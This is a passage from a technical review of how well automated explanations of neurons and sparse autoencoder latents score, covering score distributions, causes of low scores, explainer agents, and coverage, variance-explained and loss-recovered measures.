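where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to human results. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks. Chance is 0.5.

Average scores per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. The best units scored about 0.95 in almost every model, so most of the difference between models came from the lower-scoring units. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the scores of 15 models in detail. The ten with low or medium spread had a single peak and a tail of lower scores. The five with the widest spread had a second, smaller peak just above 0.5, made up of units that were mostly uninterpretable.

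A small drop in the mean score can mean that many units are much harder to interpret. Suppose good units average 0.90 and bad ones 0.55, so a model with only good units has a mean of 0.90. If a second model's mean is 0.80, then 29% of its units are bad. Someone who saw only the two means might conclude that every unit in the second model was slightly harder to interpret.

People also do poorly on the units that the program scores low. Zimmermann and colleagues picked the 42 lowest-scoring and 42 highest-scoring untested units in each of two models, then had 236 people do the task. The human results were close to the predicted scores, which averaged 0.63 and 0.59 for the hardest units in the two models and 0.99 for the easiest. Across the units with existing human data, the correlation between human and automated scores was 0.80. Even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82, because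 the number of human answers was limited.

Scores also varied by layer. They started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily and then dropped again in the last tenth. GPT-2, Llama and the vision models each had a different pattern.

These scores need a random baseline as much as scores for text explanations do. In one image model, the average score was well above chance before training. It rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined slowly as the model became more accurate. The test uses only the images that activate a unit most or least, so a unit can score highly even if its behaviour in between is unclear.

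### Whether newer methods lift the typical neuron

A method can raise the mean by improving most explanations a little or by improving a few a lot. Early work by Lee and colleagues gives some evidence about which happens, because it reports random and high-scoring neurons separately. Their prompt replaced OpenAI's long lists of tokens and activation values with plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the mean for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, and the mean for neurons that had scored above 0.35 rose more, from 0.242 to 0.293. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the new prompt made no clear difference to either group.

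*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent attempt that allows for a neuron having several unrelated triggers. It breaks a draft explanation into separate conditions, groups similar ones and writes one explanation for each group. A language model then revises each explanation over up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the version that scores best. The table gives mean scores before and after this revision.

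| Model | Layers tested | Mean score before and after revision, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5, 10, 20, 31 | 0.45 to 0.51; 0.33 to 0.39; 0.46 to 0.52; 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 0.60 to 0.66; 0.54 to 0.62; 0.52 to 0.62; 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 0.49 to 0.59; 0.47 to 0.57; 0.46 to 0.56; 0.48 to 0.57 |

The mean rose by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, which is good evidence that revision helps on average. Llama's lowest score was in layer 10, close to the dip that Choi and colleagues found at layer 11.

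The means don't show whether the typical neuron improved. For example, the mean gain of 0.10 in layer 18 of Gemma could come from all 200 neurons gaining 0.10, or from 50 gaining 0.40 while the other 150 stayed the same. In the second case, the median might not have changed.

Liu and colleagues also tested only the 200 neurons that fired most often in each layer, which is 1.4% of a layer in Llama. Rarely active neurons may respond differently to revision, so the result may not apply to them.

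Some of the gain may also come from fitting the descriptions to the test passages. The reviser uses each version's score on a set of passages to try to write a higher-scoring one. If the final scores come from the same passages, they will be somewhat too high. Choi and colleagues measured a drop of 0.04 on new passages after choosing the best of 25 descriptions, and the gains for Llama are only about 0.05.

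Having several explanations per neuron creates a separate problem for coverage. Llama's neurons got about five each, and those of the other two models got between two and three. The revision fits each explanation to one group of strongly activating passages, so a neuron's explanations can all score well without together accounting for most of its activity. A coverage study would need to combine them into one prediction and score it on passages from the neuron's whole range. Comparing this score with a single explanation's score for each neuron would also show whether the gains reach neurons in the middle of the distribution.

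## How latent scores are distributed, and why some are low

The typical SAE latent has a much better explanation than the typical neuron. The scores vary widely, though, and in some SAEs a quarter of the latents score not far above chance.

### Ratings by people

Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons by having a team member rate both without knowing which was which. They divided each unit's activations into 11 evenly spaced intervals between zero and the unit's maximum, and the rater judged sampled intervals separately against an overall explanation of the unit. The rating depended on the rater's confidence in the explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the activating text and the tokens the unit promotes. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons.

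The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it stood for. The median latent interval scored 12 out of 14, well above the 8 that the team considered quite interpretable. At least half of the latent intervals therefore scored above 8, but the median doesn't show how many more did. Latents also fire weakly far more often than strongly, so evenly spaced intervals give strong activations more weight than they have in ordinary text. The explanations fitted weaker intervals less well, so a typical firing would probably be rated lower than a typical interval.

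Intruder detection shows more of the spread. In a July 2025 version of their study, Paulo and Belrose report human results for 56 latents in SmolLM2 135M. People found the intruder 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the latents scored above 80%, one in seven scored below 30%, and the rest were in between. With so few latents, the 95% interval for the share scoring below 30% runs from about 7% to 26%.

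The small number of trials per latent cannot explain this spread, so some latents really are much clearer than others. If every latent had a true rate of 65% and 15 trials, about 6% would score above 80% and fewer than 1% would score below 30%.

### Quartiles for latents and neurons

Paulo and colleagues report medians and quartiles for larger models. The ranges in brackets cover the middle half of the units, and random guessing would score 0.5.

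| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 latents | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
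| SAE with random weights | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Random explanations | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |

In the neuron rows, a neuron counts as active only when it is among the 32 strongest on a token. This makes neurons sparse, as latents are, and slightly raises the neurons' scores.

A quarter of the latents in the larger Gemma SAE scored below 0.63 on detection, while about a quarter of the neurons scored above that. If the passing score were 0.7, between half and three quarters of the SAE's scored latents would pass, compared with fewer than a quarter of the neurons. About 30% of the SAE's latents fired too rarely to score. If they count as unexplained, coverage falls to between 35% and 53%.

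The Llama latents have a median detection score of 0.83. The quarter just above the median score between 0.83 and 0.85, while the quarter just below it score between 0.68 and 0.83. Many latents therefore have similar high scores and the rest are spread across lower ones, so the mean is probably below the median.

In the random SAE, which serves as a baseline, three quarters of the latents scored below about 0.59 on detection, while three quarters of those in the larger Gemma SAE scored above 0.63. With a threshold of 0.63, correcting for the baseline would leave at least two thirds of the Gemma latents with some real explanation, though that threshold is lenient. The random latents here scored much lower than the frozen-encoder latents that Korznikov and colleagues tested, about 30% of which passed 0.7 with a different explainer, scorer and choice of passages.

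Scores were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after the first few. In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, most of the best-explained neurons were in the first few layers. SAEs trained on the residual stream scored slightly higher than SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

### Weak activations of well-explained latents

A latent can have a passing average score even if its explanation fits many of its firings poorly. In the human intruder test by Paulo and Belrose, accuracy was up to 20 points higher for passages from the strongest decile than for those from the weakest, though it stayed well above chance even in the weakest. Latents that scored above 80% overall stayed above 75% in the weak deciles, while the others fell more steeply. The grouping partly explains this, since a latent that averages above 80% can't have low accuracy in many deciles.

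Bricken and colleagues suggest one reason for the decline, which is that a latent's direction may be slightly off from the feature it should represent. If the angle between them is θ, the latent's activation is roughly

f cos θ + g sin θ

where f is the strength of the feature and g is the strength of whatever lies along the other direction. At an angle of 20 degrees, a feature with a strength of 10 contributes 9.4, and something unrelated with a strength of 5 contributes 1.7. The latent's strong activations would nearly all come from the feature, but many of its weak ones would not.

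Weak activations could instead represent milder cases of the same thing, such as slight annoyance rather than rage. A weak passage should then be about as easy to spot among strong ones as a strong passage among weak ones. But in tests by Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3.1 70B spotted the weak passage 51% of the time and the strong one only about 13% of the time. Both figures would be near 20% if the latents simply switched on and off for one meaning, so most of them fit neither account.

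The weak firings matter because there are so many of them. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined latents in Gemma-2-2B by hand and report that activations below the top quantiles make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the top examples. In an invented example, an explanation identifies 90% of the firings in a latent's strongest decile, and this share falls evenly to 50% in the weakest. The explanation misses 30% of all firings. If the average activation falls evenly from 10 to 1 across the deciles, the missed firings account for 23% of the latent's total activation. With a specificity of 95%, the explanation would still score about 0.83 on a balanced test, so the latent would pass most cutoffs and be counted as fully explained.

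### Finding the cause of a low score

A low score can have several causes, which need different remedies. For example, rewriting a latent's explanation will help little if the latent has no single meaning. The table gives a sign and a test for each cause.

| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is poor but the latent is clean | High score on intruder detection, low score on fuzzing or detection | Write a new explanation from a wider range of passages and score it |
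| The latent mixes several things | The explanation fits some strong activations well and others not at all | Group the activating passages and explain each group |
| The latent is easier to describe by its effect | The passages have no simple pattern, but the promoted tokens do | Strengthen the latent and score a description of the change in output |
| The latent depends on distant text | Short passages that activate it seem unrelated | Remove earlier text and check whether it still fires |
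| The latent fires on a large share of tokens | Silent passages are hard to find | Measure how often it fires, then predict its strength on each token |

### Poor explanations of clean latents

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces four scores that help to separate a poor explanation from a mixed unit. The clarity score uses new texts that a language model writes from the explanation. If A is the probability that one of these texts activates the unit more strongly than a random text does, clarity is |2A − 1|, so an A of 0.9 gives a clarity of 0.8. Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing passages, after a language model has judged which ones contain the concept.

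Purity measures whether the unit's strong activations are specific to the concept. It is the average precision

Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of passages above activation threshold j that contain the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all passages with the concept that lie above the threshold. The fourth score, faithfulness, measures how much a change in the unit's activation can increase the concept in the model's output.

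One latent fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". Clarity was low because texts about belts did not activate it. Responsiveness and purity were high because the strongly activating passages contained the word. A more exact explanation should raise clarity. Another unit had an explanation that captured its main concept, but its purity was low because it also fired strongly on unrelated things. An explanation that is too broad can also lower purity, so low purity alone does not prove that a unit responds to unrelated concepts.

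Puri and colleagues also wrote new explanations for Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In a sample of 1,000 latents, mean clarity was 0.57 for the new explanations and 0.43 for those on Neuronpedia, and mean purity was 0.69 compared with 0.60. So some of the low scores were due to the published explanations. But the team had used FADE to improve its prompts, which gave the new explanations an advantage on these measures.

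Latents had higher purity than neurons from the same layer (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). A latent can respond to one fairly specific thing and still be hard to describe precisely enough for someone to write text that activates it.

This may also explain part of a disagreement about larger SAEs. Puri and colleagues found that an SAE with 65,000 latents scored lower than one with 16,000, with clarity falling from 0.57 to 0.46 and responsiveness from 0.78 to 0.71. Paulo and colleagues found that their larger SAE scored higher. Narrow latents may be easier to tell apart from random text but harder to activate with newly written text. That doesn't explain the drop in responsiveness, and the two teams also used different models.

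Parkhamchuk and Payne checked explanations of the first 50 latents in one Gemma Scope SAE and judged that 19 failed (38%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 52%). The explanations came from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for writing and scoring explanations.

| Problem with the explanation | Latents |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Missed that the latent is mainly about the output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
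| Unclear or too long | 3 |

One of the wrong explanations described a latent as firing on short substrings, but it fires on tokens ending in "u". Another explanation used 89 words for a pattern that the researchers could describe in 14. A long explanation can be accurate and score well, so these 19 failures did not necessarily all get low scores.

Comparing intruder scores with explanation scores takes less work as a way to look for bad explanations. Across the 56 latents that Paulo and Belrose tested, human intruder accuracy correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing F1 and 0.50 with detection F1, so the scores often rank the latents' clarity differently. Noise in the human scores accounts for some of the difference, so a researcher should repeat the tests before concluding that an explanation is bad.

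### Latents that mix several things

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that looks for polysemantic latents by testing several explanations at once. For each explanation, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 that should not. It ranks the explanations on seven measures, revises them and repeats the process. If explanations with different meanings finish with similar support, it flags the latent as polysemantic.

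For one latent, an explanation about code and equations scored only slightly higher than one about medical research. Another latent seemed at first to be about troubleshooting technology, but the revised explanations all added that the text was in informal French. The original explanation had missed the main pattern in a fairly clean latent. Explanations can also have similar scores because they are all equally bad, so similar scores are a convincing flag only if each explanation predicts a substantial share of the activations by itself.

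A mixed latent can still count as explained if its explanation lists everything the latent responds to. Puri and colleagues explicitly accept this, since their scores measure how well an explanation matches a unit and do not require a single theme. But the list may be long, and a scorer may struggle to apply it.

Sometimes a latent scores low because of how the SAE has divided up the model's features. In splitting, one feature becomes several narrower latents. In absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a more general one in some cases. For example, a latent for words beginning with "s" might not fire on "snake" because a separate latent for snakes fires instead. The explanation "words beginning with s" would then predict firings that don't happen, and a better explanation would have to list the exceptions. A researcher can test for absorption by checking whether a latent with a similar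 direction fires wherever the general one unexpectedly doesn't.

Training an SAE on a narrower subject may reduce these problems. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text. They report better detection and fuzzing scores than for Gemma Scope, and about 15% to 20% more variance explained. A high score shows that an explanation fits, but the latent may still be of little medical interest. On medical text, a Gemma Scope latent that fires on the word "often" scored 0.98, and one that fires on forms of "get" scored 0.99. The medical SAE, by contrast, had latents for subjects such as infectious mononucleosis, which scored 1.00.

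### Latents that are easier to describe by their effect

The latent for words about reputation, for example, scored only 0.6 on detection. Paulo and colleagues think such latents are hard to explain from their inputs because the explainer would have to reproduce the model's reasoning up to that point. Many kinds of text can lead a model to predict a word about reputation, and these texts may have little else in common.

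At layer 32, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. This tendency was much weaker in early layers, where interventions on almost any latent had effects that were hard to describe. Intervention scores rose in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output. Being close to the output is not enough to produce a clear effect, though, because latents from a random SAE still had effects that were hard to describe in late layers.

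The seven output-related latents that Parkhamchuk and Payne found make up 14% of their sample (95% interval 7% to 26%). Such latents can still score well. One seems to predict upcoming words related to applications. Delphi's description of its inputs scored 85.5% on detection, while a human explanation of what it predicts scored 55%. Detection measures how well an explanation predicts which inputs activate the latent, so a description that misses the latent's main role can score higher than an accurate explanation of its output.

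FADE shows a similar trade-off. On Gemma Scope latents, explanations based on the tokens each latent promotes had higher mean faithfulness than explanations based on activating text (0.29 versus 0.21), but lower mean clarity (0.38 versus 0.57). One short explanation may not be able to describe both the text that activates a latent and the tokens it promotes.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore built an agent, DAFI, that explains a latent's input and output separately. They ran it on 250 Gemma Scope latents, and both explanations passed for 215. For 29% of these, the input and output concerned the same concept. For 64%, the concepts were different but related. For example, one latent fires on tourism and promotes the names of destinations like Malibu and Kauai. The remaining 7% had no clear link, as with a latent that fires on "progress" and promotes British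 forms such as "whilst". Deciding whether two concepts are the same is partly a matter of judgement, but the result suggests that even a latent with a good input explanation often needs a separate explanation of its effect.

An earlier study of a one-layer model found a closer match between the inputs that activate a latent and the latent's effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude an explanation of when a latent fires and asked it to predict which tokens the latent promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Latents in a one-layer model act almost directly on the output because there are no later layers to change their effects.

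### Latents that depend on distant text

Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer passages of only 32 tokens and expected latents that depend on longer stretches of text to score poorly. For instance, a latent for the second half of a legal contract might fire on ordinary words, with nothing in the 32 tokens to show where in the contract they appear. Bricken and colleagues used even shorter passages of nine tokens when they had Claude predict activations.

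Paulo and colleagues found that changing the passage length had little effect on overall scores. This may be because few latents depend on distant text, or because the explainer could not use the extra text. A few latents could also have improved a lot without changing the overall scores much. If a longer window raised the scores of 5% of latents from 0.55 to 0.80, the mean would rise by only about 0.01.

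A direct test of whether a latent depends on earlier text is to shorten the text before the token on which it fires. If the latent stops firing, the explainer needs the removed text. Tian and colleagues left out latents that often stopped firing when their passages were shortened, so their results can't show how well explanations work for those latents. DAFI places single tokens from the vocabulary after "The" or at the start of a text. A latent that fires reliably on these short prompts does not need distant text.

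### Latents that fire on many tokens

Passage-level tests also work poorly for latents that fire very often. If a latent fires on a share r of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the probability that a 32-token passage activates it is

1 − (1 − r)³²

The formula predicts that 48% of passages will activate a latent that fires on 2% of tokens, and 97% will activate one that fires on 10%. In the second case, the few passages that don't activate the latent may be unusual in other ways, so detection would partly measure whether the scorer can recognise unusual passages. Real firings cluster, which leaves more silent passages than the formula predicts, but latents that fire often enough still have this problem.

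A more sensible test for these latents is to predict how strongly each one fires on each token of ordinary text and compare the predictions with its actual activations. There is little evidence on how well explanations of these latents would score. Jedryszek and Crook removed latents that fired too densely before scoring, and the quartiles from Paulo and colleagues do not separate latents by how often they fire.

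A latent that fires on many different tokens may still be active only rarely, for example if it responds to a rare subject that people discuss in many different words. Latents that fire on many different tokens also seem harder to explain. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped 27 latents by how much of their activation fell on the single most common token, then took each latent's best score from three methods.

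| Share of activation on the commonest token | Latents | Mean of the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 91.6% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 89.3% |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 79.0% |
| Below 10% | 5 | 76.7% |

The groups are small, but the pattern fits Heap and colleagues' finding that latents for single tokens are easy to explain. With a pass mark of 80%, most of the token-like latents would count as explained, but many of the more varied ones would not.

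### What explainer agents can recover

An explainer agent is a language model that proposes an explanation, tests it on the model under study, and revises it based on the results. Agents could help most when a latent has one clear meaning but its first explanation is poor. They might also separate the meanings of a latent that has several, though they can't reduce those meanings to one.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent built on GPT-5 that starts with four explanations for each latent. The agent writes texts to test each explanation, and can keep several if the latent responds to several things. The paper compares the agent's explanations with ones GPT-5 wrote in a single step using Neuronpedia's method, for ten latents in each of 12 layers, four from each of three models. Averaged over the 12 layers, the success rate for writing new text that activates the latent rose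 from 0.30 with the single-step explanations to 0.59 with the agent's. Accuracy in predicting activations rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

The larger gain is on the task that the agent practises while it works, so it may overstate how much the explanations improved in general. The agent did correct some mistakes. One explanation said that a latent fires on English contractions with "n't", but the agent tested "won't" and "don't", and neither activated the latent, which responds to "can't". In layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, the agent's texts still had a success rate of only 0.28.

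Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised explanation ranked above the original for about 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because up to four revised explanations were ranked against a single original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. When the original ranked first, the latent was usually mixed or poorly defined.

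DAFI has the highest success rate of these agents. Both explanations passed for 86% of its 250 Gemma Scope latents, with a 95% interval from 81% to 90%. The input explanation passes if at least 80% of the texts written to fit it activate the latent and at least 80% of texts on closely related subjects do not. Neither set includes unrelated text, so a latent that fires on both currencies and Korean grammar could pass with an explanation that mentions only currencies. DAFI also revises its explanations for up to ten rounds and keeps the best result, which gives poor explanations more chances to pass by luck.

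Practice raised DAFI's pass rate on a separate set of latents from 58% to 92%. DAFI worked through 120 latents, storing lessons from successful revisions, and most of the gain came within the first 20. Passing this stricter test also required a good account of how the input and output were related. The same latents can therefore look mostly or only partly explained, depending on how much practice the explainer has had.

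A success rate measured on one set of SAEs may not hold for another. The results were worse on Qwen-Scope, a 2026 release of SAEs for Qwen models. Liu and colleagues tested 100 of its latents in Qwen3-1.7B, giving DAFI the lessons it had learned on Gemma. The input score was 80.5%, compared with 91.4% on a sample of 100 Gemma latents. The output score was 49.0%, compared with 66.7% on Gemma, and just under the 50% a single latent needs to pass.

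Parkhamchuk and Payne found no overall gain from using an agent to explain latents. They compared it with Delphi's one-step explanations on 27 latents, using the average of detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. The agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%, and each had the best explanation for 13 latents. The agent sometimes found a good explanation and then made it worse. In one run it tried 45 rewordings to gain two percentage points, without testing any new ideas about what the latent does.

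Human experts with the same kinds of tools averaged only 67.6% and won on one latent. The two researchers suspect that the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, could not use detailed explanations well. Delphi described one latent as firing on the phrase "so far" and scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Any passage containing "so far" fits both explanations, so the drop is probably due more to the scorer than to the human explanation. But in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, human explanations of 100 latents had the same median detection score as those by Llama 3.1 70B, 0.74.

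The agent and Delphi also tended to score well or badly on the same latents (correlation 0.81). This could be because the latents themselves limit the scores, or because the scorer struggles with certain kinds of latent. Testing the low-scoring explanations with a stronger scorer would help distinguish these two causes.

These four studies mostly tested general samples of latents, so we can't tell from their averages how many low-scoring latents an agent can raise above a given threshold. Cost is one reason to start with the low scorers. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, while Paulo and colleagues' pipeline writes an explanation for about $0.0002. Running the agent on all 131,000 latents of a Gemma SAE would cost roughly $51,000 to $223,000, compared with $13,000 to $56,000 for the lowest-scoring quarter. Some latents in that quarter will have scored low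 by chance, so a fair comparison would score both the old and the new explanations on fresh passages.

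## How much of the activations and the loss the units carry

Unit coverage counts every latent once, so a latent that fires on a tenth of all tokens affects the figure as much as one that fires on one token in a million. That suits someone who wants a labelled list of latents. To measure how much of the model's activity the explanations cover, a researcher has to weight the latents and account for the activity that no latent captures.

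### Weighing the latents

Weighted coverage gives each latent i a weight wᵢ:

weighted coverage = (sum of wᵢ over explained latents) / (sum of wᵢ over all latents)

If every weight is 1, this is unit coverage. The weight can instead be the latent's total activation over a large sample of text, or the rise in the model's loss when a researcher sets the latent to zero. Activations are comparable between latents only if the latents' directions have the same length. Otherwise each activation has to be multiplied by the length of its latent's direction, as Templeton and colleagues do.

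Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents. Ten of them each fire on 20% of tokens, and none of the ten has a passing explanation. The other 990 each fire on 0.2% of tokens, and 891 of those have passing explanations. Every latent has an average activation of 5 when it fires. Removing one frequent latent raises the loss by 0.001, and removing one rare latent raises it by 0.00002.

| Weight | 10 frequent latents | 990 rare latents | Coverage |
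|---|---|---|---|
| Each latent counts once | 10 | 990 | 89% |
| Average activation per token | 10.0 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Effect on the loss | 0.0100 | 0.0198 | 60% |

The ten frequent latents are 1% of the SAE but carry half of its activation, so leaving them unexplained halves the coverage.

Real SAEs can be at least as uneven. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a TopK SAE in which about three quarters of the latents fired less than a tenth as often as the average latent. Those latents can account for at most 7.5% of all firings, so the remaining quarter account for at least 92%. A count of dead latents would not show this, because 99.3% of the latents fired at least once in a million tokens. This SAE used one in eight of its latents on each token, a far larger share than in the large SAEs for language models, so its exact figures may not apply to them.

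Weighting can also raise coverage, because latents that fire more often tend to have better explanations. But this may not hold for latents that fire on a large share of tokens, which have the most weight.

Weighting by activation and weighting by effect can give very different results. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They then set each active latent to zero and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. The five latents with the largest effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent ranked only 70th by activation, and the California latent 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues call this example somewhat cherry-picked.

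Removing latents one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each. A cheaper estimate, called attribution, multiplies a latent's activation fᵢ by the slope of the output along its direction dᵢ:

attribution = fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

where g is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation vector. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attributions for the Kobe Bryant prompt were among the ten with the largest effects. For weighted coverage, the output measure would be the loss.

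The effects of individual latents on the loss don't necessarily add up. If two latents carry the same information, removing either one may raise the loss only slightly, while removing both raises it a lot. The SAE's reconstruction error also affects the loss but doesn't belong to any latent. If using the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.02 in the invented example, adding that increase to the total would lower loss-weighted coverage from 60% to roughly 36%.

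### Fraction of variance explained

The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, measures how much of the activations the latents reproduce together. With x for an activation vector, x̂ for its reconstruction and x̄ for the average activation vector, it is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and always predicting the average vector gives 0. Subtracting the average matters because a model's activations often have a large constant part. Suppose the squared length of x averages 100, of which 80 comes from the constant part, and the squared error averages 6. The variance is 20, so the FVE is 1 − 6/20 = 0.70. Dividing by 100 instead would give 0.94, most of which would come from reproducing the constant part.

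The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained each had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of at least 0.65, so their latents left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. For comparison, a JumpReLU SAE (one common design) with frozen random directions reached an FVE of 0.58 on Gemma-2-2B.

Variance is only a rough guide to what matters for the model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys several results on this point. In one, Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance at one place in a model had no effect on the output after the first token. A standard SAE still used 593 latents for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. Good explanations of all 593 would raise unit coverage but explain little that the model uses.

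A small share of the variance can also have a large effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues built directions from how strongly an activation affects the chance that the model produces a given word, now or later. They split concept vectors into a part made from 16 of these directions and a remainder. The first part held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the same part of another concept's vector brought that concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication of it. Still, an SAE could in principle have an FVE above 0.9 and miss a part like this one.

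### Loss recovered

A more direct test puts the reconstruction into the running model in place of the original activations and measures how much worse the model predicts text. With L for the model's normal loss, L_rec for the loss with the reconstruction and L_zero for the loss when the activations are set to zero,

loss recovered = 1 − (L_rec − L) / (L_zero − L)

*ProtSAE* (2025), a study of protein models, uses this form, and the formula in *SAEBench* (2025) is algebraically the same. If deleting an MLP layer raises a model's loss from 2.0 to 2.5, and using the SAE's reconstruction instead raises it to 2.1, the SAE recovers 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 80% of the loss.

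The main SAE of Bricken and colleagues, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79% of what the MLP layer contributes to their one-layer model. Their SAE with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. The smaller SAE used about 52 latents per percentage point recovered, and the larger one added about 8,200 for each further point. The larger SAE also had a weaker sparsity penalty, which lets more latents fire at once, so the extra latents alone would probably have added less than 15.5 points.

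Bricken and colleagues warn that the fraction of the loss an SAE recovers may mislead, because they expect a long tail of features in which each further gain takes more features than the one before. So an SAE that recovers 94.5% of the loss may have found much less than 94.5% of the features.

### Why zero ablation is a generous reference

The score depends on how much the deletion raises the loss, as well as on the quality of the reconstruction. Deleting one MLP layer in a deep model still lets the residual stream carry information past it. Setting the residual stream to zero deletes everything the model has computed from the text so far, which makes the loss so large that almost any reconstruction scores well.

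In the invented figures below, the normal loss is 2.0 and the reconstruction always raises it to 2.18.

| What the reference does | Loss with the reference | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Sets one MLP layer to zero | 2.5 | 64% |
| Replaces the residual stream with its average | 8 | 97% |
| Sets the residual stream to zero | 12 | 98.2% |

The reconstruction does the same damage in every row, so Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores based on zero ablation with scores based on mean ablation, which replaces the original activation with the average. *SAEBench* uses zero ablation, while Makelov and colleagues argue for mean ablation.

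Two measures of the same SAE can differ greatly in how much of the model it seems to capture. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4. Measured against zero ablation, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

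The two figures are compatible because a model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows. As a simplified model of this, suppose the loss follows L = aC^(−b), where C is the compute and a and b are constants. The compute that would give the loss L_rec is then a fraction

C_rec / C = (L / L_rec)^(1/b)

of the original. If b is 0.04, the exponent is 25. A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.18 then corresponds to about 12% of the compute, even though it is only 1.8% of the gap to zero ablation in the table. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish the losses behind its 10%.

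The 10% is a fraction of training compute, not the share of GPT-4 that the SAE explains. A model trained with a tenth of the compute can still do most of what the full model does, because each tenfold increase in compute improves loss by a fairly small amount. The comparison is useful because it measures the damage on a scale that doesn't depend on how badly the model breaks when part of it is deleted. It requires data on how loss falls with compute in similar models, which developers have but outside researchers often lack. The 10% figure also covers only one SAE at one layer, tested on passages of 64 tokens.

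FVE and loss are related, but no general formula converts one into the other. When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of an SAE, keeping its type and sparsity fixed, the increase in loss followed a regular curve when plotted against squared error. But TopK SAEs increased the loss less than other types with the same squared error.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The SAE error is the difference between an activation vector and its reconstruction, x − x̂. If this error were pure noise, adding latents would not help much and nothing important would be missing. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested how predictable the error is, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

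A linear regression on the original activation vector predicted the size of the error on each token, accounting for between 70% and 95% of the variation in squared error. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. An average FVE of 0.75 can therefore include tokens on which the reconstruction is much worse, and a wider SAE will tend to reconstruct those same tokens poorly.

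Engels and colleagues then predicted the error vector itself. Their predictions accounted for 15% to 72% of its variation, averaged over the vector's dimensions. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. Linear error does not come only from SAEs making every reconstruction slightly too small. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, but its cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5.

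In the middle layers of Gemma 2, linear error fell as SAEs grew, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. In some other layers, nonlinear error also fell somewhat. Engels and colleagues infer that linear error contains many features a larger SAE could learn, and that nonlinear error contains fewer.

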